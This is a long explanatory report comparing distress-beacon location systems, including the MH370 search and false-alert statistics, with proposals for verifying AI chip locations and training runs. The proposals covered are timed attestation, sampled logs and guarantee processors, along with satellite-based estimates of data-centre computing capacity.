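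The Boeing 777 had four emergency transmitters. The one fixed above the rear cabin ceiling would activate in a crash, and the pilots could also switch it on from the cockpit. A portable one was in a coat closet near the front. The other two were packed inside evacuation slides and transmitted only on older frequencies that satellites no longer monitored. No rescue agency or other aircraft reported a signal from any of the four. The Malaysian investigation team notes that deep water blocks these signals and that an impact can damage the transmitter, its wiring or its antenna. The lack of a signal is therefore compatible with many causes of the loss.

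Investigators derived the search area from the aircraft's routine satellite communications. Its terminal for telephone calls and data connected to a ground station through a geostationary satellite belonging to Inmarsat, a British communications company. If the connection had been idle for some time, the ground station checked that the terminal was still online, and the terminal replied automatically. At other times the terminal initiated a reconnection. Seven of these exchanges, known as handshakes, took place over about six hours after the last radar contact. The ground station recorded the arrival time and frequency of each signal from the aircraft.

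ATSB (2015) calls the timing measurement the burst timing offset. The terminal transmitted on a schedule set by the ground station, so any extra delay showed how far the signal had travelled between aircraft and satellite. The aircraft was somewhere on the ring of points on Earth at that distance from the satellite. One geostationary satellite can't do this for a distress beacon, because the ground station doesn't know when the beacon transmits. Some proposals for locating AI chips also depend on timing a reply.

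The frequency measurement, called the burst frequency offset, roughly indicated how the aircraft was moving. The terminal adjusted its frequency to cancel the Doppler shift from the aircraft's motion, but its correction assumed a stationary satellite. The satellite was actually moving slightly, which left a small error that differed between northern and southern routes. A southern route fitted the records better. The ATSB's *Assistance to Malaysian Ministry of Transport* explains how this, together with radar data and the aircraft's range limits, placed the aircraft on an arc in the southern Indian Ocean.

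The handshakes came about once an hour, far less often than a beacon's bursts, went through a single satellite and contained no position. The ATSB points out that nobody intended this kind of data for tracking an aircraft. In the terms used for training runs, they were closer to a signature than to a distress signal. They were useful only because the terminal was still working and the ground station had kept the records.

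They also left a large area to search. The surface search ended on 28 April 2014, and ships then began to search the sea floor. In June 2026 the Malaysian government extended a "no-find, no-fee" contract with the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity. About 7,400 square kilometres remained, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026). That is about 95 times the area of a circle with a 5-kilometre radius, the usual accuracy of a position computed from a beacon's signal. The company has since resumed the search (Schuler, *Ocean Infinity Resumes Search for Missing Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370*, 2026).

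### Transmitters that start before the crash

After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, a multinational working group recommended a transmitter that would activate while the aircraft was still in the air, before an impact could destroy it. Airliners now carry such devices, which at first send a burst every five seconds. The aircraft's systems trigger them on detecting signs of an emergency, such as a sudden change of altitude or an unusual acceleration. The concept also includes a trigger for the failure of the equipment that monitors those signs, so switching it off would raise an alert.

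The ATSB's *Aircraft tracking* describes two changes to ICAO's rules. Since November 2018, airlines have had to track their larger aircraft at least every 15 minutes in areas where air traffic control tracks them less often than that. Since January 2025, an aeroplane in distress has had to automatically transmit data that gives its position at least once a minute, if it is heavier than 27 tonnes and received its first airworthiness certificate in 2024 or later.

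An airliner at 900 kilometres an hour covers 225 kilometres in 15 minutes, so with one position every 15 minutes, searchers could have to cover a circle of about 160,000 square kilometres. With one position a minute, the circle shrinks to about 700 square kilometres. The one-minute rule does not apply to older aircraft, and the ATSB expects its effect to be limited for decades while they remain in service. Some airlines have fitted the new equipment voluntarily.

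Airbus has offered a new emergency transmitter on some models since 2023. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Fruits of tragedy*, it would send the aircraft's position during the emergency as well as the final point of impact at sea. Boeing was still working on certifying one in 2024. The new transmitters can replace one of the two that an airliner must carry, and in some cases this removed the 121.5 MHz signal that search teams follow at close range. ICAO has since required at least one automatic transmitter on each commercial aircraft to also send that signal.

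### False alerts

Most alerts are not emergencies. In 2024 the false-alert rate was 96.6%, which Cospas-Sarsat describes as one real event in every 29 activations. From 2016 to 2020 the rate stayed between about 96% and 97%. It includes undetermined cases, in which searchers found neither a person in distress nor a beacon. Some of those may have been real emergencies, for instance if the beacon sank with a boat.

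Common causes of false alerts include careless testing, mishandling during maintenance or disposal, faulty beacons, and water reaching the switch of a stored ship beacon. A hard landing can also set off an aircraft's transmitter. Cospas-Sarsat especially wants to prevent unintended activations of the new airliner transmitters, because these start sending signals after five seconds and send them so often that they could overload the system and disrupt rescue and air traffic services.

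Individual beacons are much more reliable than the 96.6% false-alert rate suggests. If one in 29 activations in 2024 was a real emergency, the year's 1,171 emergencies imply about 34,000 activations, from about 3.35 million beacons. Roughly one beacon in 100 therefore gave a false alert that year, while only one in 2,900 signalled a real emergency. Most alerts are false because emergencies are so rare, and detectors of secret training runs would have the same problem.

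In 2020, the number of false and undetermined alerts from aircraft beacons equalled 4.2% of the aircraft beacons in service, compared with 1.0% for ship beacons and 0.4% for personal ones, according to ICAO. Partly to reduce false alarms, Cospas-Sarsat is designing second-generation beacons that can exchange messages with a rescue centre, a concept its governing council approved in October 2025. For now, the quickest way to check a doubtful alert is often to phone the registered owner, which is possible only because the beacon's message contains an identity.

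### The end of the 121.5 MHz signal

Older beacons transmitted only a warbling tone at 121.5 MHz, with no identifying code. A ground station could calculate a beacon's position from the tone's Doppler shift, but it could not tell whose beacon it was or always be sure that the signal came from a beacon. Because the tone contained no message for a satellite to store, the satellite could only relay it live, so beacons could not be detected where no ground station was in range.

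The coded 406 MHz signal solved these problems. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, has long recommended 406 MHz transmitters because they give more accurate positions, get alerts through sooner and identify the aircraft. Satellites stopped processing the old frequency in February 2009, which affected many people. In 1999, according to CNES, about 600,000 old beacons were in circulation, compared with 200,000 new ones.

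Anyone who kept an old beacon lost satellite coverage. Wings Magazine, a Canadian aviation publication, warned pilots that the safety provided by the old transmitters would be "virtually zero" after the change, since only a nearby aircraft or receiver could pick them up. Governments could reduce this loss by requiring people to replace their beacons. Australia and New Zealand required many pleasure boats to have 406 MHz beacons before the deadline, according to Cospas-Sarsat (2009). Canada's rules for aircraft came later.

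The 406 MHz signal did not fix the older weaknesses of aircraft beacons. *Current Emergency Locator Transmitter (ELT) Deficiencies and Potential Improvements Utilizing TSO-C91a ELTs*, a 1990 NASA report, records that a committee of US rescue agencies had complained of a two-thirds failure rate and a 97% false-alarm rate. Failures have since become less common, but the share of false alerts across all 406 MHz beacons is almost the same. The new signal may also save little search time, since Wallace's dissertation on aircraft searches found that aircraft with 406 MHz transmitters took only slightly less time to locate than those with older models. Transmitters with GPS seemed to do better, but there were few cases.

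### No proof of who sent the message

The basic beacon message contains an identity but no signature or secret key to prove that the message is genuine. Its check bits only correct transmission errors, so another transmitter could in principle send a valid message with someone else's identity. This is tolerable for distress beacons because their users want rescuers to find them and gain nothing by posing as someone else.

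Two other checks offer some protection against false signals, though neither proves which device sent the signal. False coordinates in a message could conflict with the position the system computes, and a call to the registered owner may reveal that the beacon is still in storage.

The newer beacons improve communication more than authentication. Cospas-Sarsat's 2026 status paper describes no cryptographic proof of identity for second-generation beacons or for the planned two-way messages. Those messages would let a rescue centre ask how many people are in danger and what has happened. The answers would make a mistaken alert easier to recognise, but someone faking an emergency could lie in reply.

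### Finding transmitters that never asked for help

Cospas-Sarsat can also locate some transmitters whose operators have not called for help. Other radio equipment sometimes transmits in the 406.0–406.1 MHz band without authorisation and drowns out distress beacons. The Doppler method needs a fairly steady signal but no message, so a ground station can estimate where the interference comes from, as it does for a beacon.

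In the United States, a computer system checks whether the ground stations' estimates point to a persistent source of interference. Once it has enough good data to place the source within about 12 kilometres, it refers the case to the Federal Communications Commission, the US radio regulator. ITU (2012) describes this arrangement and notes that interference prevents or impairs beacon detection in some areas. The United States and other countries also send monthly reports to the ITU, whose radio bureau then asks the government responsible for the area to stop the emissions immediately.

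The reports are public. In 30 reports that the ITU received between 28 January and 1 May 2025, 13 countries recorded 353 observations, according to ITU's *Monitoring Programme band 406-406.1 MHz (Resolution 205, COSPAS-SARSAT)*. Different countries may have counted the same transmitter, so the number of sources is probably smaller. Nineteen reports listed transmitters in Syria, 18 in Russia and 16 in Ukraine. Thailand's four reports listed only transmitters in Thailand.

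Syria, Russia and Ukraine appear in the reports for January, February and March. This suggests that ITU requests often fail to end the interference, although new transmitters may have replaced old ones. Governments differ in how willing or able they are to act, and the satellites can only locate the source.

Locating sources of interference is the closest Cospas-Sarsat comes to detecting a non-cooperative target, but the target still has to transmit on the frequencies that the satellites monitor. The interference matters to the system, and the system can find it, because it is on those frequencies. ITU (2018) extended the recommended monitoring to the bands immediately on either side, 405.9–406.0 and 406.1–406.2 MHz. This method cannot detect a transmitter that is outside the monitored bands or switched off.

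## The case for making AI chips report themselves

Manufacturers could turn a training run into a cooperative emitter by building chips that report where they are and what they compute. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a detailed design for such a system. Its aim is to make a verifier confident that nobody has used a large number of AI chips for a forbidden training run. (Chinchilla is a language model that the AI company DeepMind trained in 2022.)

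An outsider can learn little about a training run by looking at the data centre. Shavit points out that training a harmless model and training a dangerous one take the same hardware and differ only in their code and data, so the evidence that separates them is inside the computers. Scher and Thiergart (2024) add in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that chips are easier to track than data centres, because few factories can make chips, while secret data centres may be hard to find and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

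### A register of chips

A verifier first needs to know which chips exist and who owns them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the kind that efficient training requires. Shavit proposes that an international group of governments count what those plants produce. Each company that handled a chip on its way to the customer would be responsible for it if it went missing. Once the chip reached its final owner, the group would record its identity number and the owner's name in a directory, and update the entry after a sale or an accident.

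Without a directory of chips, an operator could buy extra chips in secret, declare only the rest and pass every inspection. The directory is meant to help inspectors check that a declaration leaves no chips out, which nuclear safeguards call completeness.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a narrower register for chips that leave the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, has records of what companies shipped, but these do not show which chips a site holds today. Nvidia also sells through server builders and distributors, and the distributors supply many small resellers, so chips become harder to trace with each sale.

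BIS could test such a register by choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner who had already sent a chip to another country would struggle to get it back in time. Inspectors could also visit, but a serial number on a label is weak evidence that the real chip is there. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server builder, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers to convince inspectors that equipment was still there after it had left. A chip that is switched on and can prove its identity electronically is much harder to imitate.

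### Timing a signed answer

Advanced AI chips can already prove their identity, a process called attestation. Each chip contains a secret key. A server sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the server checks the signature. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, and an old signature can't be reused because the number is different each time. A distress beacon sends its identity without this kind of proof.

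The time the answer takes also shows how far away the chip can be. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne developed this idea in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They would put servers called landmarks at known places and have them time the answers. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If an answer comes back after *t* milliseconds, the signal has made the journey twice, so the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

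300 × t / 2 kilometres

A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. If the signal went by optical fibre, the limit is about 1,000 kilometres, because light moves through fibre at about two-thirds of its full speed.

Any delay, deliberate or not, raises the limit, so a chip can seem farther away than it is. It cannot seem nearer than the 1,500-kilometre limit allows, provided that the landmark can be trusted and the key is still inside the chip. The 1,000-kilometre limit is less secure because part of the route might be faster than ordinary fibre.

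Brass and Aarne give an example based on real network measurements. A Japanese company says its chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal takes 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way between data centres in the two cities, so the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out China. If the company has secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds and the limit becomes 4,848 kilometres. The longer delay does not prove the chip is in China, but it gives investigators a reason to ask where it is.

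The first result does not rule out Shanghai if the signal could have travelled at the full speed of light. At that speed, 4.665 milliseconds corresponds to 1,400 kilometres, and Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka. To rule out Shanghai whatever route the signal took, the verifier would need a landmark closer to the chip, for instance in Tokyo.

Internet traffic follows indirect cables and waits in busy equipment, so its travel time gives only a loose limit on distance. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Brass and Aarne expect that if verifiers used the strict speed-of-light limit, chips in permitted places would often fail the test, perhaps in more than half of cases. The remedy is again more landmarks, especially near countries that are barred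 from receiving the chips.

### How this differs from locating a beacon

Cospas-Sarsat needs several satellites to locate a beacon from arrival times, because the transmission time is unknown. When a landmark sends a request to a chip, the sending time is known, so one landmark is enough to find a distance. That distance is only a maximum, because the reply may have taken an indirect route. The landmark therefore places the chip somewhere inside a circle, whereas the MH370 records placed the aircraft on a ring, because radio signals travel in a straight line.

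Several landmarks give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap. With well-placed landmarks, researchers have reduced the typical error to less than 10 kilometres in tests where no owner was trying to mislead them. An owner who delays the answers to some landmarks more than others can shift the calculated position. Export enforcement can avoid much of this problem by checking only whether the chip is close enough to a trusted landmark to rule out a forbidden country, because extra delay can only make the chip fail that test.

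A chip could also report coordinates from a satellite-navigation receiver, as most beacons do. Brass and Aarne advise against relying on this, because data centres tend to block the satellite signals and researchers have faked them with equipment that cost about $200. Rescuers can usually trust a beacon's coordinates because its user wants to be found.

### Emergency signals and regular check-ins

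Beacons are normally silent because they transmit only when something is wrong, so Cospas-Sarsat cannot tell whether a silent beacon is in a drawer or on the sea floor.

A government could instead require every chip to respond at regular intervals, so that a missing response would raise an alarm. Brass and Aarne suggest that regulators look for chips that never report, chips that stop reporting, and chips whose response times suddenly change, since someone may have moved them. Shavit would likewise treat an owner's refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. Since the disappearance of MH370, aviation has also adopted rules that require airlines to track their aircraft throughout a flight.

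Regular check-ins also produce false alarms, because chips break and stop reporting. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, about 4,500 of a million registered chips would fail each year, or 12 a day, and power cuts and network failures would cause more false alarms. The owner can usually explain a missed check-in by producing the broken chip, but someone has to ask for it. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use timed answers as the first check and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

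A chip's silence raises an alarm only if the chip is on the register. The verifier expects no check-ins from an unlisted chip, so it learns as little from that chip's silence as from a beacon's. Even a registered chip cannot report until someone installs and connects it. A thief could therefore divert it during shipping or storage without causing a missed check-in, unless the register also set a deadline for its first report.

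### Logs that inspectors can sample

A location check does not show what a chip is doing, so Shavit proposes also logging the training itself. A large model has too many parameters for one chip, so each chip holds a portion and updates it at every step. Software built into the chip would interrupt the work at random moments, copy that portion and calculate a hash, a short code that changes completely if the data change even slightly. The chip would store the hash or send it, signed, to a trusted server. The hash does not reveal the model, but it prevents the operator from later passing off different parameters as the ones that were on the chip. The timing must be random because an operator who could predict it might swap in harmless data beforehand.

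An inspector can then examine a sample of chips instead of all of them, because a large run leaves traces on many. Suppose that an owner has 100,000 H100s and the legal limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. Copies from the first 10²⁵ FLOP prove nothing, since the operator could have stopped there, so Shavit's method is designed to catch runs of at least twice the limit. The second 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 3,900 chips for a month at full speed, or 3.9% of the owner's stock. If a chip logs a copy every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of logging at least one in that month. A chip chosen at random therefore has about a 3.7% chance of containing the evidence. If the inspector examines *s* chips, the chance of missing the run is

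(1 − 0.037)ˢ

An inspector who examines about 62 chips a month has a 90% chance of detecting the run within a month. Shavit's table gives yearly figures for several sizes of run at the same chance of detection. The two largest runs in the table were projections.

| Training computation | Inspections a year, 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
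| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Google's PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Inspectors must examine about a quarter of the chip stock each year for a run the size of GPT-3, but less than 1% for a run near 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column matters if several owners each contribute a few chips to a shared run, because a verifier must then treat the world's chips as a single stock.

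Shavit estimated that in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, finding a 10²⁵ FLOP run would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that is 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would take about ten times as many. The number of inspectors needed also rises in proportion to the world's total computing capacity, which has grown a great deal since 2023.

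### Re-running declared work

A copied portion of a model is useful only if the inspector can find out which training run it came from. Shavit would therefore require operators to keep a transcript of every run, containing the training data in order, the settings, and complete copies of the parameters saved at intervals. The inspector picks a few intervals, starts from the saved copy at the beginning of each, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next saved copy. The two should be very close, but small hardware errors will keep them from matching exactly. Checking a few intervals takes far less computing than repeating the whole run.

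Operators will not hand their data and models to a rival government. Shavit proposes a small cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The operator first gives the inspector only hashes of the transcript. Later, the operator loads the transcript into the trusted cluster, which checks it against the hashes and repeats the chosen steps. The inspector learns whether the transcript is genuine and whether the run followed the rules.

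The same records can help show that an operator did not carry out a secret training run. If genuine declared work accounts for all the time on its registered chips, no time is left on them for one. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

Re-running is the least secure part of the design. Researchers have fooled earlier versions of the test with false transcripts, and Shavit left open how to build a reliable one. The verifier has some advantages, since an operator must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests will follow. Scher and Thiergart think building a cluster both sides trust is "a tall order". AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit would have to exempt some chips from logging until inspectors can reliably tell that work from training.

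### A sealed processor beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that would do much of an inspector's job. It would sit next to each AI chip, inside the same sealed enclosure, with access to all the data and instructions that enter or leave the chip. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys, and the designers could also make that circuit destroy the chip.

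The guarantee processor issues signed receipts for the work. If three chips contribute to one result, each receipt records how many FLOP its chip supplied, and a processor adds them up and issues a new receipt for the total. The receipts travel with the results from chip to chip, so the final one covers everything back to the random numbers that training started from. The verifier might see only that training used fewer FLOP than the agreed limit, not the exact figure or any details of the model's design. The chip could also keep its exact location private by timing the landmark's answers itself and reporting only that it is in a permitted area.

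The processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking any step that would take a run over the limit or by requiring several governments to approve a large run. Petrie and colleagues treat enforcement as optional. They accept that early versions would need occasional inspections and a register of owners, because nobody should trust a new security device completely.

Supporters of self-reporting chips expect ordinary customers to pay for some of the development. Companies that spend heavily on a model want to protect it from theft, and cloud customers want proof that their data remain private. Chipmakers already sell security features for these purposes, and the same features can produce evidence for a verifier. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

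### Where this stands in late 2026

Location checks are much further along than logs or receipts, mostly because the United States wants to stop smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks on exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, but it was not yet law in early December. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an *MIT Technology Review* article, it is one of three chip-security bills that senators are considering for the annual defence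 bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software for customers to monitor their chips. A year later it made the software compulsory for some customers. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States will have to use it to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. The requirement does not cover what the chips compute.

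Independent engineers have also built a basic location check for the H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers rented from Google, which suggests that a verifier might not need to build its own network. Brass and Aarne estimated that a simple system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later estimate, based on more servers and higher running costs, is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers alone. Both sums are small compared with Nvidia's profits.

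*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It concludes that timed answers, backed by physical inspections, are the best available method and would produce useful leads, but that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. The report calls for one organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

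Measuring training is at a much earlier stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. H100s already have counters that record their FLOP, but engineers designed these for finding faults, and an owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough to matter. If work started now, that would be between about 2032 and 2034.

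### Older chips, tampering, privacy and distrust

A new requirement would not cover chips that people already own. By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that Shavit's design needs, and governments could not locate all of them. Shavit replies that old chips matter less as new ones get faster, and that they only set a minimum size for the runs a verifier can detect. That minimum could stay high for years, since 10,000 unmonitored H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at 40% of full speed. Existing chips are less of a problem for location checks, because H100s and other recent chips may need only a software update.

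Owners also have unlimited physical access to their chips. Shavit concedes that a skilled enough government could defeat a chip's protections, but expects this would usually leave damage an inspector could find. In that case the system only needs to make tampering visible, as the seals on nuclear material do. Ansari also argues for this standard. But it works only if inspectors can examine the chips, which a smuggler will not allow.

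The secret key is the weakest point of a location check, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer for the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Brass and Aarne compare imperfect checks to a spam filter, which is worth having even though clever messages get through. That is a fair defence of using imperfect checks for export controls, where catching some smugglers is a gain, but a treaty that limits training may fail if a verifier misses a single large run.

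Privacy is easier to protect in a location check than in a log. A timed answer usually shows only the country or region, which data centre owners have seldom kept secret. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, say the checks would not enable government surveillance. Evidence about training is more sensitive, which is why both Shavit and Petrie's group put so much effort into hashes, trusted clusters and receipts with few details. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system to control computing could be abused, and suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule.

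China has already objected to the idea of American chips that report their location. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China would also have reason to distrust logs from American-owned chips, because the manufacturer might have given the US government a way to switch them off.

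Petrie and colleagues answer that the security design should be public, so that experts from every country can look for hidden functions. They would also let each side take finished chips apart to check them against the design. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have already agreed to use an open design called Caliptra for part of their chips' security. A public design would not determine who writes the software updates or who holds the register. A country that makes its own chips could still leave the system by producing some without the extra processor.

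## The case for finding training runs from outside

People who favour detecting training runs from outside point out that a data centre must draw electricity, shed heat and occupy land even if its chips report nothing. A satellite can photograph the building without a treaty, a software update or the owner's consent, whoever made the chips inside. An operator can hide a beacon by leaving it switched off, but has to run the chips to train a model.

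A Cospas-Sarsat beacon transmits in brief 5-watt bursts, which average about a twentieth of a watt. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts gives off about two billion times as much power, nearly all of it as heat. The beacon is still easier to recognise, because it sends an identity code in a reserved frequency band. The data centre's heat carries no code and has to be distinguished from the effect of sunlight. The midday sun delivers roughly a kilowatt per square metre, so 100 megawatts is about what falls on ten hectares of ground. An outside monitor therefore has plenty of signal but has to work out what produced it.

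Cooling equipment is the best clue. Epoch AI argued in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that operators can hardly hide the huge chillers that keep billions of dollars of hardware from overheating. The sites Epoch AI had tracked by then took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power, so an analyst may see a site long before its first training run.

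### Ships that do not broadcast their position

The best precedent for this kind of search is the use of radar satellites to find ships. Many ships carry an automatic identification system, which broadcasts their identity and position by radio. Like a beacon, it reveals only the ships whose crews carry it and leave it on. Radar satellites can find ships without it, at night and through cloud, because they send out microwave pulses and a metal hull returns a strong echo against open water.

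*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) combined satellite images of coastal waters worldwide from 2017 to 2021 with the positions that ships had broadcast. It found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21–30% of transport and energy vessel activity did not appear in public tracking. Many of the untracked fishing vessels were breaking no rule, because countries often do not require fishing boats to broadcast, so an untracked ship is only a reason to look further.

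A treaty inspectorate could check completeness in the same way, by counting what is there, subtracting what owners have declared and investigating the rest. This is harder for data centres than for ships, because data centres stand among warehouses and factories, while a hull appears bright on radar against a fairly even background. Radar also shows whether a ship is there, which is the main question, but a picture of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing.

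### From cooling towers to computing power

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public effort to measure AI data centres from outside. According to its *Methodology*, analysts usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements, social media or other databases, then use satellite images to help locate it. When they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. A search for one of Meta's sites in Ohio also turned up sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

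The analysts look for rectangular cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup diesel generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. They look for all three together because any one of them could belong to a factory. In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the number of generators, the number of buildings and the owner.

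The cooling equipment then provides an estimate of the power. It has to remove about as much heat as the computers produce, so its size limits how much computing the building can do. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit removes, given its type and the number and size of its fans. The power that the computing equipment uses, known as IT power, is then

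IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling must also remove.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well this can work. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and from these the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gives the capacity as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies

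144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%. Epoch AI assumes that a Google building at peak load uses 20% more power than its computers do, and that its cooling capacity lies between those two amounts. The computers in this building can therefore draw somewhere between 175 and 210 megawatts.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s for the whole site. Estimating the number of chips from power is less direct, because satellites cannot image the chips. If the owner has not disclosed them, Epoch AI looks at which chips the company was acquiring about three months before the building opened. For Google's chips, it then divides the IT power by 1.74 to allow for other processors, memory and network equipment, which leaves about 136 megawatts for the AI chips. Dividing that by the power of a single chip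 gives the number of chips.

A wrong guess about the chips can therefore matter more than a miscounted fan, as these estimates for three sites show.

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Google Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 395 | 904,000 | 2,290 |
| Huawei Horinger, November 2026 | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
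| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, December 2026 | 221 | 108,000 | 490 |

Epoch AI estimates that the last two sites, both in China, use Huawei's chips, which do less computing per watt. Google's chips are improving so quickly that the Omaha site is due to gain more than four times its present computing capacity while its power rises by two-thirds.

The power estimates can also be wrong. Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be half or double what the model predicts, but the errors have been smaller in practice. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true capacity, and elsewhere its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the figure from another source. Epoch AI adjusted the model based on these comparisons, so they are a weaker test than new sites would be. It expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value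 80% of the time.

The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI's analysts at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Some of Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, although each can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

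In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. The estimated share was 44% in September 2026, across 86 sites, and 46% by 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The world total comes from estimates of chip sales, so the share measures how much of the hardware Epoch AI has traced to a known place.

This coverage is not a detection rate. Epoch AI deliberately starts with the largest sites, so much of what is missing may be easy to find once someone looks. But few of the owners were trying to hide their sites, and most of the first leads came from material that companies and journalists had already published.

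### Watching a Chinese site from orbit

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a report on a data centre that Huawei is building at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch estimated that the site had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. The timeline in Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* gives the evidence for each building and relies on small details.

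Workers began clearing land in October 2023. In June 2025 Epoch AI's analysts judged that the first building was running, because it was structurally complete and a satellite image showed coloured smears around some of its cooling fans. Many satellite cameras record each colour at a slightly different moment, so only a spinning blade leaves a coloured smear. In March 2026 condensed water vapour was visible above some of the first building's towers. Another building had towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not yet count it. By May that building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

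| Date of image | Buildings judged to be running | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 |

At 40% of peak speed, 81,000 H100s could repeat the training of GPT-4 in about a week. Horinger is much smaller than the largest American sites, but it has far more computing power than a training run needs to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

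Epoch AI based only part of its estimate on the images. An official ceremony marked the start of construction, and a local government announcement helped the analysts date the completion of the next building. Images of the roof cannot show how full the building is, so Epoch AI used a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area to account for empty racks.

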